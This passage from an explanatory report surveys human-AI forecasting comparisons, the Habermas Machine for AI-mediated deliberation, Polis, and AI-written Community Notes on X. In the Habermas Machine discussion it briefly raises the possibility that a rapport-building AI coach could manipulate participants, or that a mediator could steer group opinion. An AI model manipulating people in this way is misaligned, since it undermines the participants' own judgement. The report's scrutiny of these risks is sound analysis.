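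This objection is a fair criticism of ForecastBench but doesn't explain the FutureEval results. Metaculus's professionals forecast the same questions as the bots, at about the same time, and could discuss them. Good Judgment cites those professionals as evidence that people still lead AI by a large margin, which was true in the first half of 2025 but not in 2026. Good Judgment's own superforecasters are a different group and might do better.

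Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy human forecasts. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and an earlier institute report found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anyone could improve on those prices. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

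Much of an AI's accuracy on market questions may therefore come from other people's judgement. Top human forecasters, in turn, already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Contests between people and AI therefore partly compare two hybrids, one in which a person makes the final forecast and one in which the AI does. If FutureEval's professionals had such help, the near tie suggests that having a person make the final forecast added little on questions that resolve within a few months.

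### When pooling improves on the better forecaster

People can still improve an AI's forecasts without being more accurate than it is, provided they make different mistakes. For two forecasts f and g of the same event, the Brier score of their average is exactly

average of the two Brier scores − ¼(f − g)²

Suppose the engineer and the AI both score 0.08 over many questions and their forecasts always differ by 10 percentage points. Averaging the forecasts lowers the score by 0.0025, or about 3%. If they always differed by 20 points, averaging would lower the score by 0.01, or 12.5%. When one forecaster is worse, the simple average beats the better one only if the gap between their scores is less than half the average squared difference between their forecasts. If the forecasts always differ by 10 points, the gap must be less than 0.005.

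If people and AI systems are now equally accurate, averaging their forecasts will give a better Brier score than either gets alone, unless they always agree. But the improvement will be small if both use the same news and market prices.

Tiwari and colleagues tested pooling where the AI was clearly the weaker source. They collected 4,974 questions with known outcomes and existing forecasts. The forecasts came from the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold for 2,941 questions, from crowds of forecasters for 1,513, and from statistical models of data series, such as economic indicators, for the other 520. Four open-weight language models then forecast each question without web search or access to the existing forecast.

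The researchers went through the questions in date order and set the weights for each forecast using only questions that had already been resolved. They estimated one set of weights for all sources together and another for each source, because a model might add more to a small crowd than to a large market. They then averaged the two sets, giving the source's own weights a share of n/(n + 50), where n was its number of resolved questions. That share reached half after 50 questions.

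The best of the four models was about 25% less accurate than the existing forecasts, but pooling all four with those forecasts still lowered the Brier score by 3.35%, from 0.0757 for the existing forecasts alone to 0.0732. The models pooled only with one another scored 0.0873, so adding the existing forecasts reduced their error by 16%. Most of those forecasts came from people, so in this case human input improved the AI predictions much more than the reverse. The systems that now match professionals are far better than these four models, so people probably have less to add to them.

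The models were most useful where few people had taken part. On Polymarket, the improvement was 0.0004 and could be due to chance, compared with 0.0037 on Manifold and 0.0048 for the forecasting crowd INFER. The models received an average combined weight of 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Perhaps large crowds had already used most of the information in the models' forecasts, although markets with many participants may also differ in other ways.

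The models made these forecasts after the events, so some outcomes may have leaked into their training data, even though that data officially ended at least 31 days before each forecast date. On a separate set of 1,173 more recent questions, pooling improved the score by 0.0023, but the 95% interval included zero.

The models could add about half as much value when they were given the existing forecast before making their own. The experiment didn't test whether seeing an AI's forecast first reduces the value people can add by as much.

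### When people add nothing

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) describes a tournament in which people were less useful. The task was to rank 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise. The projects were still raising money, so nobody knew the outcome. Each language model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. 346 managers also judged pairs of projects, and three investors with MBAs ranked all 30. The models and the people had the same information.

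The researchers measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, while the best investor scored 0.45 and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, which was better than the investor alone but worse than Gemini alone.

Relative skill and overlap account for this loss. If r is the correlation between the two rankings, the correlation of their average with the true ranking is approximately

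(0.74 + 0.45) / √(2(1 + r))

A result of 0.67 implies that the correlation (r) between the investor's ranking and Gemini's was about 0.58, the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues found between investors and leading models. An equal-weighted average would have beaten Gemini only if r had been below about 0.29. Giving Gemini more weight would have avoided the loss, but at a correlation of 0.58 even the best weights would have left the result at 0.74, because the investor's ranking added almost no useful information to Gemini's.

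Two equally skilled judges can overlap far more than two unequal ones and still improve each other's rankings. GPT-5 Mini reached 0.71 alone, and when Csaszar and colleagues combined it with Gemini, the combined ranking reached 0.77. By the same formula, the two models' separate rankings had a correlation of about 0.77 with each other. The improvement could be due to chance, but it shows why a second AI may be a better partner for an AI than a much less accurate person.

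The tournament may understate what people could add. It covered only thirty projects, and even the difference between Gemini and the best investor was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). The researchers also identified Gemini as the best model only after seeing the results, and an investor choosing a model beforehand might have picked a worse one. When the researchers ran the models on a second set of projects, the models' accuracy rankings on the two sets had a correlation of only 0.54. People also could not use information of their own, such as what they learned from talking to a project's founder.

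How well the managers did also depends on the measure of success. They were poor at ranking all 30 projects, but the five they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices. An organisation looking only for a few big successes would have rated the managers much higher than their rank correlation suggests. However, several models did about as well on this measure, so it doesn't show that the managers would have improved on AI.

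### People and machines in the same market

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, tried to combine people and AI in prediction markets. In April 2023, they ran markets on whether 30 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Each contract paid out if the finding replicated, so its final price served as a probability. The traders were researchers in the relevant field, simple AI agents trained on 402 earlier replications, or both. The agents used 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and its authors' records, and were not language models.

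The table shows the average absolute difference between the final price and the outcome (0 or 1), based on five findings per field. Lower is better, and a price that stayed at 0.5 would score 0.5. The researchers ran human-only markets in just three fields.

| Field | People only | People and agents | Agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
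| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Political science | – | 0.386 | 0.480 |
| Education | – | 0.488 | 0.458 |
| Marketing | – | 0.490 | 0.430 |

Adding people to the agents reduced the error in four of the six fields. But people alone did much better than the mixed market in psychology, and they had a slightly lower average error across the three fields with all three kinds of market (0.443 against 0.453). Chakravorti and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed both people alone and agents alone.

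The agents had little to contribute. When they traded alone, their final prices for the 30 findings were all between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted that every finding would replicate. The market also mixed the people's and agents' judgements before either group had answered separately. Each agent had $500 to trade and each person had $25, and some people said they had followed price trends, which the agents had helped to create.

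For the 15 findings with all three kinds of market, the final prices had Brier scores of 0.262 for agents, 0.258 for mixed markets and 0.244 for people. A plain average of the agents' and people's prices would have scored 0.239, better than any of the three. With only 15 findings, its lead over people alone means little, and a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But the result fits the other evidence that it is better to combine forecasts after people and AI have made them separately.

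### Forecasts that compare choices

All these tests measure predictions of what will happen. The town council also needs to know what would happen with and without the flood barrier. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but expect it to improve gradually. A new test is under way.

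Conditional forecasts are hard to score because a forecast can't be checked if its condition is never met. If a town council builds a barrier, nobody will learn whether the forecast for the town without one was right.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the council about what the barrier would do. Suppose the coming decades have a 50% chance of being stormy, and the council has an 80% chance of building the barrier if they look stormy and a 20% chance if they look calm. In stormy decades, the chance of a serious flood is 40% with the barrier and 60% without it. In calm ones, it is 5% with the barrier and 10% without.

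If the council builds, the decades are probably stormy, so the chance of a flood is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%. If it doesn't build, they are probably calm, and the chance is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but together they make the barrier look harmful. To find its effect, the council has to use the same odds of stormy decades in both cases. If those odds are 50%, the chance of a flood is 22.5% with the barrier and 35% without it.

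An AI could do this for many more factors than the weather. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a team of people to forecast but manageable for an AI. At least one company offers something similar, though according to Astral Codex Ten no study has measured how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. This lets them check forecasts in a way that isn't possible in the real world, but success in the game may not carry over to real questions about towns and sea walls.

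### Forecasts over decades

The barrier will have to last for decades, but forecasts in the Metaculus Cup reach only four months ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge in forecasts that span years. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly. There is also little evidence on how well people forecast over long periods, and Astral Codex Ten mentions only one study of forecasts over 25 years.

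People and AI can make the same forecasting mistakes, as their predictions of AI progress show. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated that progress every year. It cites their estimate in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. Some experts reply that good forecasters should be wrong about 5% of the time when they are 95% confident, and that many underestimates of AI progress may be a single mistake repeated. If so, combining human and AI forecasts wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because both erred in the same direction. Both usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which may work badly when change is unusually fast.

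People are more likely to improve an AI's forecast when they know something it doesn't. An engineer who finds a broken pump in Mill Lane, or a resident who knows that the contractor is about to go bankrupt, can correct an AI with a far better forecasting record. They lose that advantage once somebody tells the AI, though it still needed a person to notice the fact first.

People also choose what to forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that no benchmark tests this. The council might ask for the chance that the sea will rise above a four-metre barrier and receive an excellent forecast. A resident who remembers the last storm might ask whether the barrier would trap rainwater in the streets behind it. An AI might think of that question too, but the accuracy of its sea-level forecast wouldn't show whether it had.

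## AI as mediator of a group discussion

A resident who suspects that a flood barrier would trap rainwater can improve the town's decision only if other people hear the concern. They may not hear it at a public meeting, where a few people do most of the talking and others keep unpopular views to themselves. An AI mediator collects everyone's opinion and proposes statements that the group might endorse. The best-studied example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built at Google DeepMind and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher whose theory of democracy centres on public argument.

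### From private opinions to a group statement

Groups of about five people spend 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first writes an opinion in private, usually with reasons. A language model then uses the opinions to write 16 candidate statements for the group. The model is a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that the researchers trained further on statements that earlier groups had rated highly.

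A second, smaller model, called the reward model, predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates, given that person's opinion. It assigns each statement a score s for each person, and the scores imply a choice between any two statements:

probability that the person prefers statement i to statement j = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Two statements with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a statement that leads by one point has a 73% chance. The researchers trained the model to make these probabilities fit earlier participants' rankings.

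The system then runs a simulated election, using the predicted rankings as votes, and selects the winning statement. It repeats this process to produce several statements, which the participants read and rank. The same voting rule picks a winner from their actual rankings. Each person then writes a private critique of the winner, and the system generates revised statements from the opinions and critiques. In the UK citizens' assembly that tested the system, each group received four revised statements, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026). The participants rank the revised statements too, then choose between the first winner and the revised winner.

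Participants never talk to one another or read one another's opinions. Professional mediators call this approach caucusing, because the mediator meets each party privately before making a proposal.

### How the voting rule chooses a statement

Suppose five residents are discussing the flood barrier. Statement A supports a barrier across the whole marsh, B supports a shorter one that spares half the marsh, and C opposes any barrier. The table shows how each resident would rate the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

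| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three residents | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Each of the other two | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Average rating | 4.6 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time, based only on how people rank them. Three of the five residents prefer A to both B and C, so A wins.

These comparisons sometimes form a cycle. Suppose three of seven residents rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 5–2, B beats C 5–2, and C beats A 4–3. The Schulze method resolves the cycle by comparing chains of wins, judging each chain by its narrowest win. The narrowest win in A's chain to C, through B, is 5–2, while C beats A only 4–3, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A beats B 5–2 and B's only chain back to A includes C's 4–3 win. A therefore wins overall.

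The Schulze method also keeps near-identical statements, which a language model can easily produce, from splitting the vote. If the machine wrote three almost identical versions of A for the five residents, counting only first choices might give each version one vote and let C win with two.

Other reasonable rules would choose B, including a utilitarian rule, which maximises the average rating, and a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, which maximises the rating of the least satisfied person. DeepMind researchers explored both kinds of rule in a 2022 predecessor of the machine. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains the disadvantages of ratings. One person's 7 may not mean the same as another's, and people can gain influence by exaggerating. If A's three supporters rated B at 1 instead of 6, B's average would fall to 2.6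 and A would win.

But rankings discard useful information about how strong each preference is. In this example, three residents only slightly prefer A to B, while the other two strongly prefer B. A town that wants the majority to prevail should choose a rule that picks A, and one that wants a statement everybody can accept should choose a rule that picks B. The designers have to make this choice between values before anybody writes an opinion.

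The choice matters more if some people have more to lose. If the two residents who oppose A would lose their livelihoods along with the marsh, it may be unfair to give them the same weight as people who would lose only a view. Spang and Coeckelbergh raise this problem in a letter to *Science* titled *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*.

The outcome also depends on the reward model's accuracy. If it wrongly predicted that one of A's three supporters preferred B, B would win the simulated election. The residents might never find out, because they see only the statements that win. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, so the mistakes could mainly affect particular groups. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings and letting them correct errors.

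### What the 2024 experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups and appointed one member of each as mediator. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and they could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44% of the time. In their abstract, the researchers link this preference to 5,734 participants, but only 439 people, including the mediators, took part in the comparison. The rest helped to train the machine or took part in other experiments.

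The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and people tended to favour longer statements, but they still endorsed the machine's statements more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate group of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

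The critiques also helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. These participants ranked revised statements higher if the machine had received their critiques than if it hadn't.

The researchers also measured how united each group was by subtracting the percentage of members on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. A 3–2 split scores 20 points, a 4–1 split 60 and a unanimous group 100. In three experiments with 1,692 people in total, the average score rose by about 8 points after AI mediation. One person switching to the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of these experiments, the share of unanimous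 groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 372 people rated one another's opinions instead of the machine's statements, and their groups became no less divided. The machine's statements therefore reduced division more than reading other people's opinions did, but the experiment doesn't show that the machine works better than conversation, because these participants didn't talk to one another either. The effect may not require AI, since in an exploratory analysis, groups converged by a similar amount when they preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's.

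A mediator could also produce agreement by ignoring the minority. To check for this, the researchers used a model that converts text into numbers, and placed each opinion and group statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group, and its opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statements. That weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, presumably because minority members had criticised the first version. The measure is rough, since the positions of people's written opinions on this line correlated at only 0.64 with their own ratings of where they stood.

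Minorities gained influence over the wording, but on balance opinion moved towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that people shifted their views simply because they had seen more statements supporting the majority.

Most participants in the earlier experiments came from an online recruitment platform, so the researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. This virtual citizens' assembly met for three one-hour sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as before, and their groups also became less divided.

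There was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for the other three shifts, towards encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Views on Brexit didn't change.

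### What researchers have tested since

The 2024 study is still the founding result for AI mediation, but its language models are now old. In one comparison, its specially trained machine did better than an ordinarily prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, though today's models might change that result. Several later experiments have instead studied people talking to one another with help from an AI.

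In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money among charities. In the second of its two studies, participants' average satisfaction rating was 4.5 both with and without an AI facilitator. Their average rating for feeling heard was 4.4 with one and 4.5 without. A facilitator may therefore do little to improve how people feel about a discussion if they can already talk in a small group.

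In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on their views with an AI's guidance before a group discussion. During the discussion, the gap between the two most extreme opinions in their groups narrowed by an average of 0.56 points, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 points in the two comparison conditions. Discussion itself can therefore bring people closer together, which makes it more important to compare the Habermas Machine with groups that talk.

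A town would also need people willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They hadn't seen an AI mediator's statements, so experience with a good mediator might change some minds.

### Participation, equality and deliberation

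The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies face a trilemma, because it is hard to achieve political equality, mass participation and careful deliberation all at once. A referendum lets all voters take part and counts their votes equally, but they don't have to think much about the question. An online forum lets many people argue, but organised groups can dominate it. In the deliberative polls that Fishkin developed, a representative sample receives balanced information and discusses it in moderated groups, but most of the population can't take part.

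Tessler and colleagues argued in 2026 that AI mediation could ease this trilemma, and their case is strongest for participation. No human mediator could combine 1,000 written opinions, but a language model can read them all at once. However, the machine has been tested only with groups of up to five. The researchers warn that a system designed to win approval from a much larger group might produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check whether a statement drew on opinions nobody had expressed.

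They therefore suggest working in stages. A town could divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, and the machine would help each table agree on a statement. The tables would be grouped into ten clusters of ten, and the machine would look for agreement within each cluster, then among the clusters. Residents could check their own table's statement and follow it through the later stages.

This approach is untested, and stages can distort the result. Suppose each stage adopted the majority's position. A position could then win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 residents. This is very unlikely if the town assigns people to tables at random, but more likely if neighbours sit together. Compromise statements would reduce the problem, and a final vote by all residents could reveal it.

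AI mediation also saves the mediator more work than it saves the participants. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) point out in *HABERMOLT* that people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. Their platform avoids this by having AI agents deliberate in people's place.

The machine promotes equality by giving everyone one vote in the simulated election. Participants also write instead of speaking, so confident speakers can't dominate the discussion. But people who write well may still have an advantage, because the reward model has to infer their preferences from a paragraph. An AI coach could help others express their views, but Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a coach that builds rapport with people could also manipulate them.

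The AI mediator helps least with deliberation. It doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement, and the UK assembly left out the expert evidence that citizens' assemblies normally hear. The designers suggest adding an AI system that answers factual questions from reliable sources, or one that helps participants correct one another, as AI-written fact-check notes can on social media. They recognise that either could steer people towards a particular conclusion. There is evidence that AI mediation can produce statements that small groups like, but its benefits for mass deliberation are still mostly a prediction.

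### Mapping disagreement with Polis

Polis, an online platform older than the Habermas Machine, already handles large numbers of people in a simpler way. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote similarly and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them.

In the barrier example, Polis would probably put the three supporters of A in one group and the two supporters of C in another. If people agree with any statement they would rate above 4, all five residents would agree with B. Polis would therefore identify B as common ground, even though the Schulze method picks A. It would also show the town that residents disagree about A and C.

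But somebody would have had to write B first. The Habermas Machine can generate a compromise that none of the residents thought of, and it uses the reasons in their opinions, which a vote doesn't record. Tessler and colleagues see this as the main limitation of platforms like Polis. According to Low and colleagues, Polis aims to give a picture of disagreement, while the Habermas Machine aims to offer a shared position to act on. The town might reasonably use Polis to find out where people disagree, then an AI mediator to draft a compromise on those points.

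### The objection that this is not deliberation

Some political theorists object that the Habermas Machine leaves out the most important part of deliberation. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) call it "deliberation without citizens", because participants never have to defend their opinions to one another. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) divides online deliberation into gathering opinions, reflection, structured exchange and synthesis. Of these, the Habermas Machine lacks structured exchange between people.

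At a meeting, the engineer could tell the resident who is worried about rainwater that pumps will remove it, and the resident could reply that the pump in Mill Lane has already failed once. The engineer would then have to answer or concede the point. With the machine, both might write their opinions and receive a statement that any barrier needs good drainage. They could both endorse it without finding out which of them was right about the pumps.

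The critics also object to making agreement the goal. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the designers have misunderstood Habermas, who thinks people should be open to reaching agreement but accepts that they may not reach it. Deliberation should also help people work out what they want, whereas the machine takes their preferences as given and looks for the statement that best satisfies them. In the abstract of *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe is more sympathetic to using AI in deliberation, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it includes everyone's moral views.

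Palomo Hernández also describes the machine's standard of fairness as utilitarian. That description fits the 2022 predecessor better than the 2024 machine, whose voting rule would choose A over B in the barrier example even though B has the higher average. The critics also have a political objection that better software wouldn't resolve. They think democracy needs parties, unions and social movements, and that Google has a commercial interest in making AI look beneficial to society.

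The designers reply that a group statement can set out both what the group agrees on and where it still disagrees, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. They add that the machine only makes proposals, which participants can criticise or reject. They also defend private participation, because people may be more honest when nobody is judging them. In surveys after the experiments, most participants said they had learned about other viewpoints, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

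The defence of privacy is good, because exchanging views doesn't always improve a group's judgement, as the experiments that Hemmatian and colleagues cite show. The critics haven't shown that groups that argue face to face would reach better conclusions than groups that use the machine. They also overstate their case when they attribute participants' changes of mind to an algorithmic calculation, since the machine's statements draw on reasons other participants wrote.

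The reply about disagreement is less convincing. The machine can describe a disagreement, but it selects statements by how highly it predicts people will rank them, and a vague statement may rank higher than one that names a painful conflict. The outside judges' ratings suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in groups of five, but it may become one in other settings. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI agents took part as ordinary members of a group, and some groups converged on wording that was more abstract and less informative. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of turning opinions into a single statement and found that none was best at both representing participants and giving policymakers something specific to act on. They covered only ten discussions and used language models as judges.

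One possible remedy is to select statements by more than expected endorsement. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes the score

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well a statement reflects each cluster of opinions, diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters, and erasure measures how far it omits important critiques. Setting the four weights again means choosing between values, so Zaghouani wants organisers and participants' representatives to agree on limits for them in advance. Each statement would also have to name any unresolved conflict. The system would test whether an opinion had influenced a phrase by removing the opinion, regenerating the phrase and checking whether the phrase changed. The resident could then learn what had happened to the point about rainwater and challenge the wording.

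Nobody has yet tested this design. It would make the machine more accountable, but the engineer still wouldn't have to answer the resident. To change that, the town could let people read and reply to one another's critiques before the machine revises its statement. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly recommends using AI to support the relationships between people in a deliberation. Sharing the critiques would remove some of the protection that privacy gives, so the town might hide people's names.

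### Whether agreement is a sign of better judgement

The 2024 experiments measured how much people liked the statements and how far they agreed afterwards. They didn't measure whether the groups' conclusions were correct, which nobody could have done for most of the questions. Less division isn't evidence that a group has chosen well, though it is still useful, since a town has to agree on something before it can build anything.

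Agreement after mediation can make a conclusion look better supported than it is. Suppose five residents consider whether the barrier would trap rainwater. Each is independently right 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely at the start. When all five agree, they are right 98.6% of the time. When they split 3–2, the majority is right only 70% of the time, because the two dissenting judgements cancel out two of the majority's three.

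Suppose a group splits 3–2 and a mediator persuades the two in the minority to join the majority without giving anyone new information. The group is now unanimous but still right only 70% of the time. A council that saw only the final result might think the conclusion was almost certain. If mediation always worked like this, groups would be right exactly as often as if they had taken a majority vote at the start.

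Mediation could improve on that if it spread useful information. If one of the two dissenters knew about the failed pump, a good statement would mention it and might persuade the other three. The 2024 results could mean that people changed their minds because the statements brought the arguments together well, or because a text presented as the group's opinion made them want to go along with it. People who read one another's opinions directly had access to the same reasons but didn't converge, so the reasons alone are less likely to explain the change.

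The shifts across groups in the UK assembly are also hard to interpret. Tessler and colleagues suggest that deliberation helped shared perspectives to emerge. But all the groups used the same machine, so any slant in its statements could have moved them in the same direction. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction of the shifts (p = 0.15). This is somewhat reassuring, but they used the same rough measure of slant as they did for minority opinions, so they could have missed a modest effect.

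A better test would use questions with known answers and give each group member only some of the relevant facts. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) did this with 414 people, who had to choose between candidates, of whom candidate A was the correct choice. Some groups had no AI, some had an AI that helped members individually, and others had an AI that addressed the whole group. The AI that addressed the whole group was best at bringing out the facts that favoured A. In half of the groups that used it, two or three members ended up with access to information about all of A's outstanding qualities.

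Sharing the facts makes a correct choice possible, but a group can still misjudge them. The relevant facts are also harder to identify when deciding what a marsh is worth than when choosing a candidate. The council should therefore keep the residents' original opinions about the barrier alongside the final statement. Those opinions show how far residents agreed before the mediator influenced them. If opinions changed a lot, the council has reason to ask which fact or argument caused the change.

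## AI drafts and speaks, people rate and approve

An AI system can write a thousand statements about the flood barrier in an afternoon, but the residents will read only a few of them. Two arrangements are meant to save people's attention by having AI produce the content while people keep the final say. On the social media platform X, AI systems write corrections to misleading posts, and volunteers decide which ones appear. On Habermolt, the platform that Low and colleagues built, AI representatives join discussions on behalf of people, who can check and change what their representatives wrote.

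### How raters decide which notes appear

X's programme, Community Notes, began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). With a simple average, the political side with more raters would decide what appears. The model in *Birdwatch* (2022) instead looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core formula:

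predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is how readily raters in general find notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, so their product is positive when the two match. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness score. The system estimates all these numbers from the ratings, and X shows a note only if its helpfulness score is high enough.

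Suppose a post says the flood barrier will bankrupt the town. One note on the post mocks the barrier's opponents, and another links to the council's budget. Ten people of average leniency rate both notes. Eight of them support the barrier (fᵤ = 1), two oppose it (fᵤ = −1), and μ is 0.5.

| | Supporters' average | Opponents' average | Overall average | Viewpoint fₙ | Helpfulness iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
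| Partisan note | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cross-partisan note | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

Viewpoint accounts for all the ratings of the partisan note (0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for supporters and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for opponents), so its helpfulness score is 0. If the threshold is 0.2, X displays the budget note but not the partisan one, even though the partisan note has the higher average rating.

The real system also pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, which matters most for notes with few ratings. Suppose this pull counts as much as five ratings, and equal numbers from each side rate the budget note. Its score would then be 0.17 after ten ratings and 0.2 after 20.

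A high score means that people with different viewpoints found a note helpful, but they could all be wrong. The model also places viewpoints on a single scale, so it may miss divisions that don't follow the usual political lines. A 2024 study of displayed notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate, but people rather than AI had written those notes.

### AI note writers

Li and colleagues, some of whom worked at X, proposed letting AI systems write Community Notes while only people rate them. They argued that trust in the notes comes from who evaluates them rather than who drafts them. X accepted the first AI writer in September 2025. AI writers can write notes only on posts that users have flagged, for example by requesting a note, and X labels their notes as AI-generated.

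AI's share of notes grew quickly. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street, found that AI systems wrote 7.4% of all notes in the first seven months and 13.9% of those that X displayed. By November 2025, the most prolific contributor was an AI, according to *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the displayed notes, the publication Indicator reported.

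The latest detailed figures come from Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, they report that their own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. By September, X was displaying 86% more notes a day than just before AI writers joined. People still covered posts that AI missed, as 30% of posts with a displayed note had no AI-written proposal, while 42% had no human-written one. Miller and colleagues take the 42% to mean that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it, but some people may never have seen the post.

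R Street found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. People can write about any post, including ones that few others think need a note, so this gap doesn't show that AI writes better notes. Li and Bakker (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, between 1,614 notes from their AI writer and 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But the AI could write a note only after users flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness on average (0.21 against 0.18).

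They also conclude that AI notes received better ratings across the political spectrum, but the advantage on the scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Under their main model, the most strongly right-leaning raters would have preferred human notes.

Raters praised the AI notes' sources and neutral language. Their most distinctive complaint was that a note wasn't needed. This appeared in 37% of the less favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI often corrected jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims, so people are still useful for deciding whether a post needs a correction.

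### How an AI representative takes part

In Community Notes, people judge texts that AI has written, while in Habermolt the AI also speaks and votes for them. The AI first interviews its user and saves what it considers important to a text file, its "memory". It then looks through the open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those where it thinks it knows the user's views well enough.

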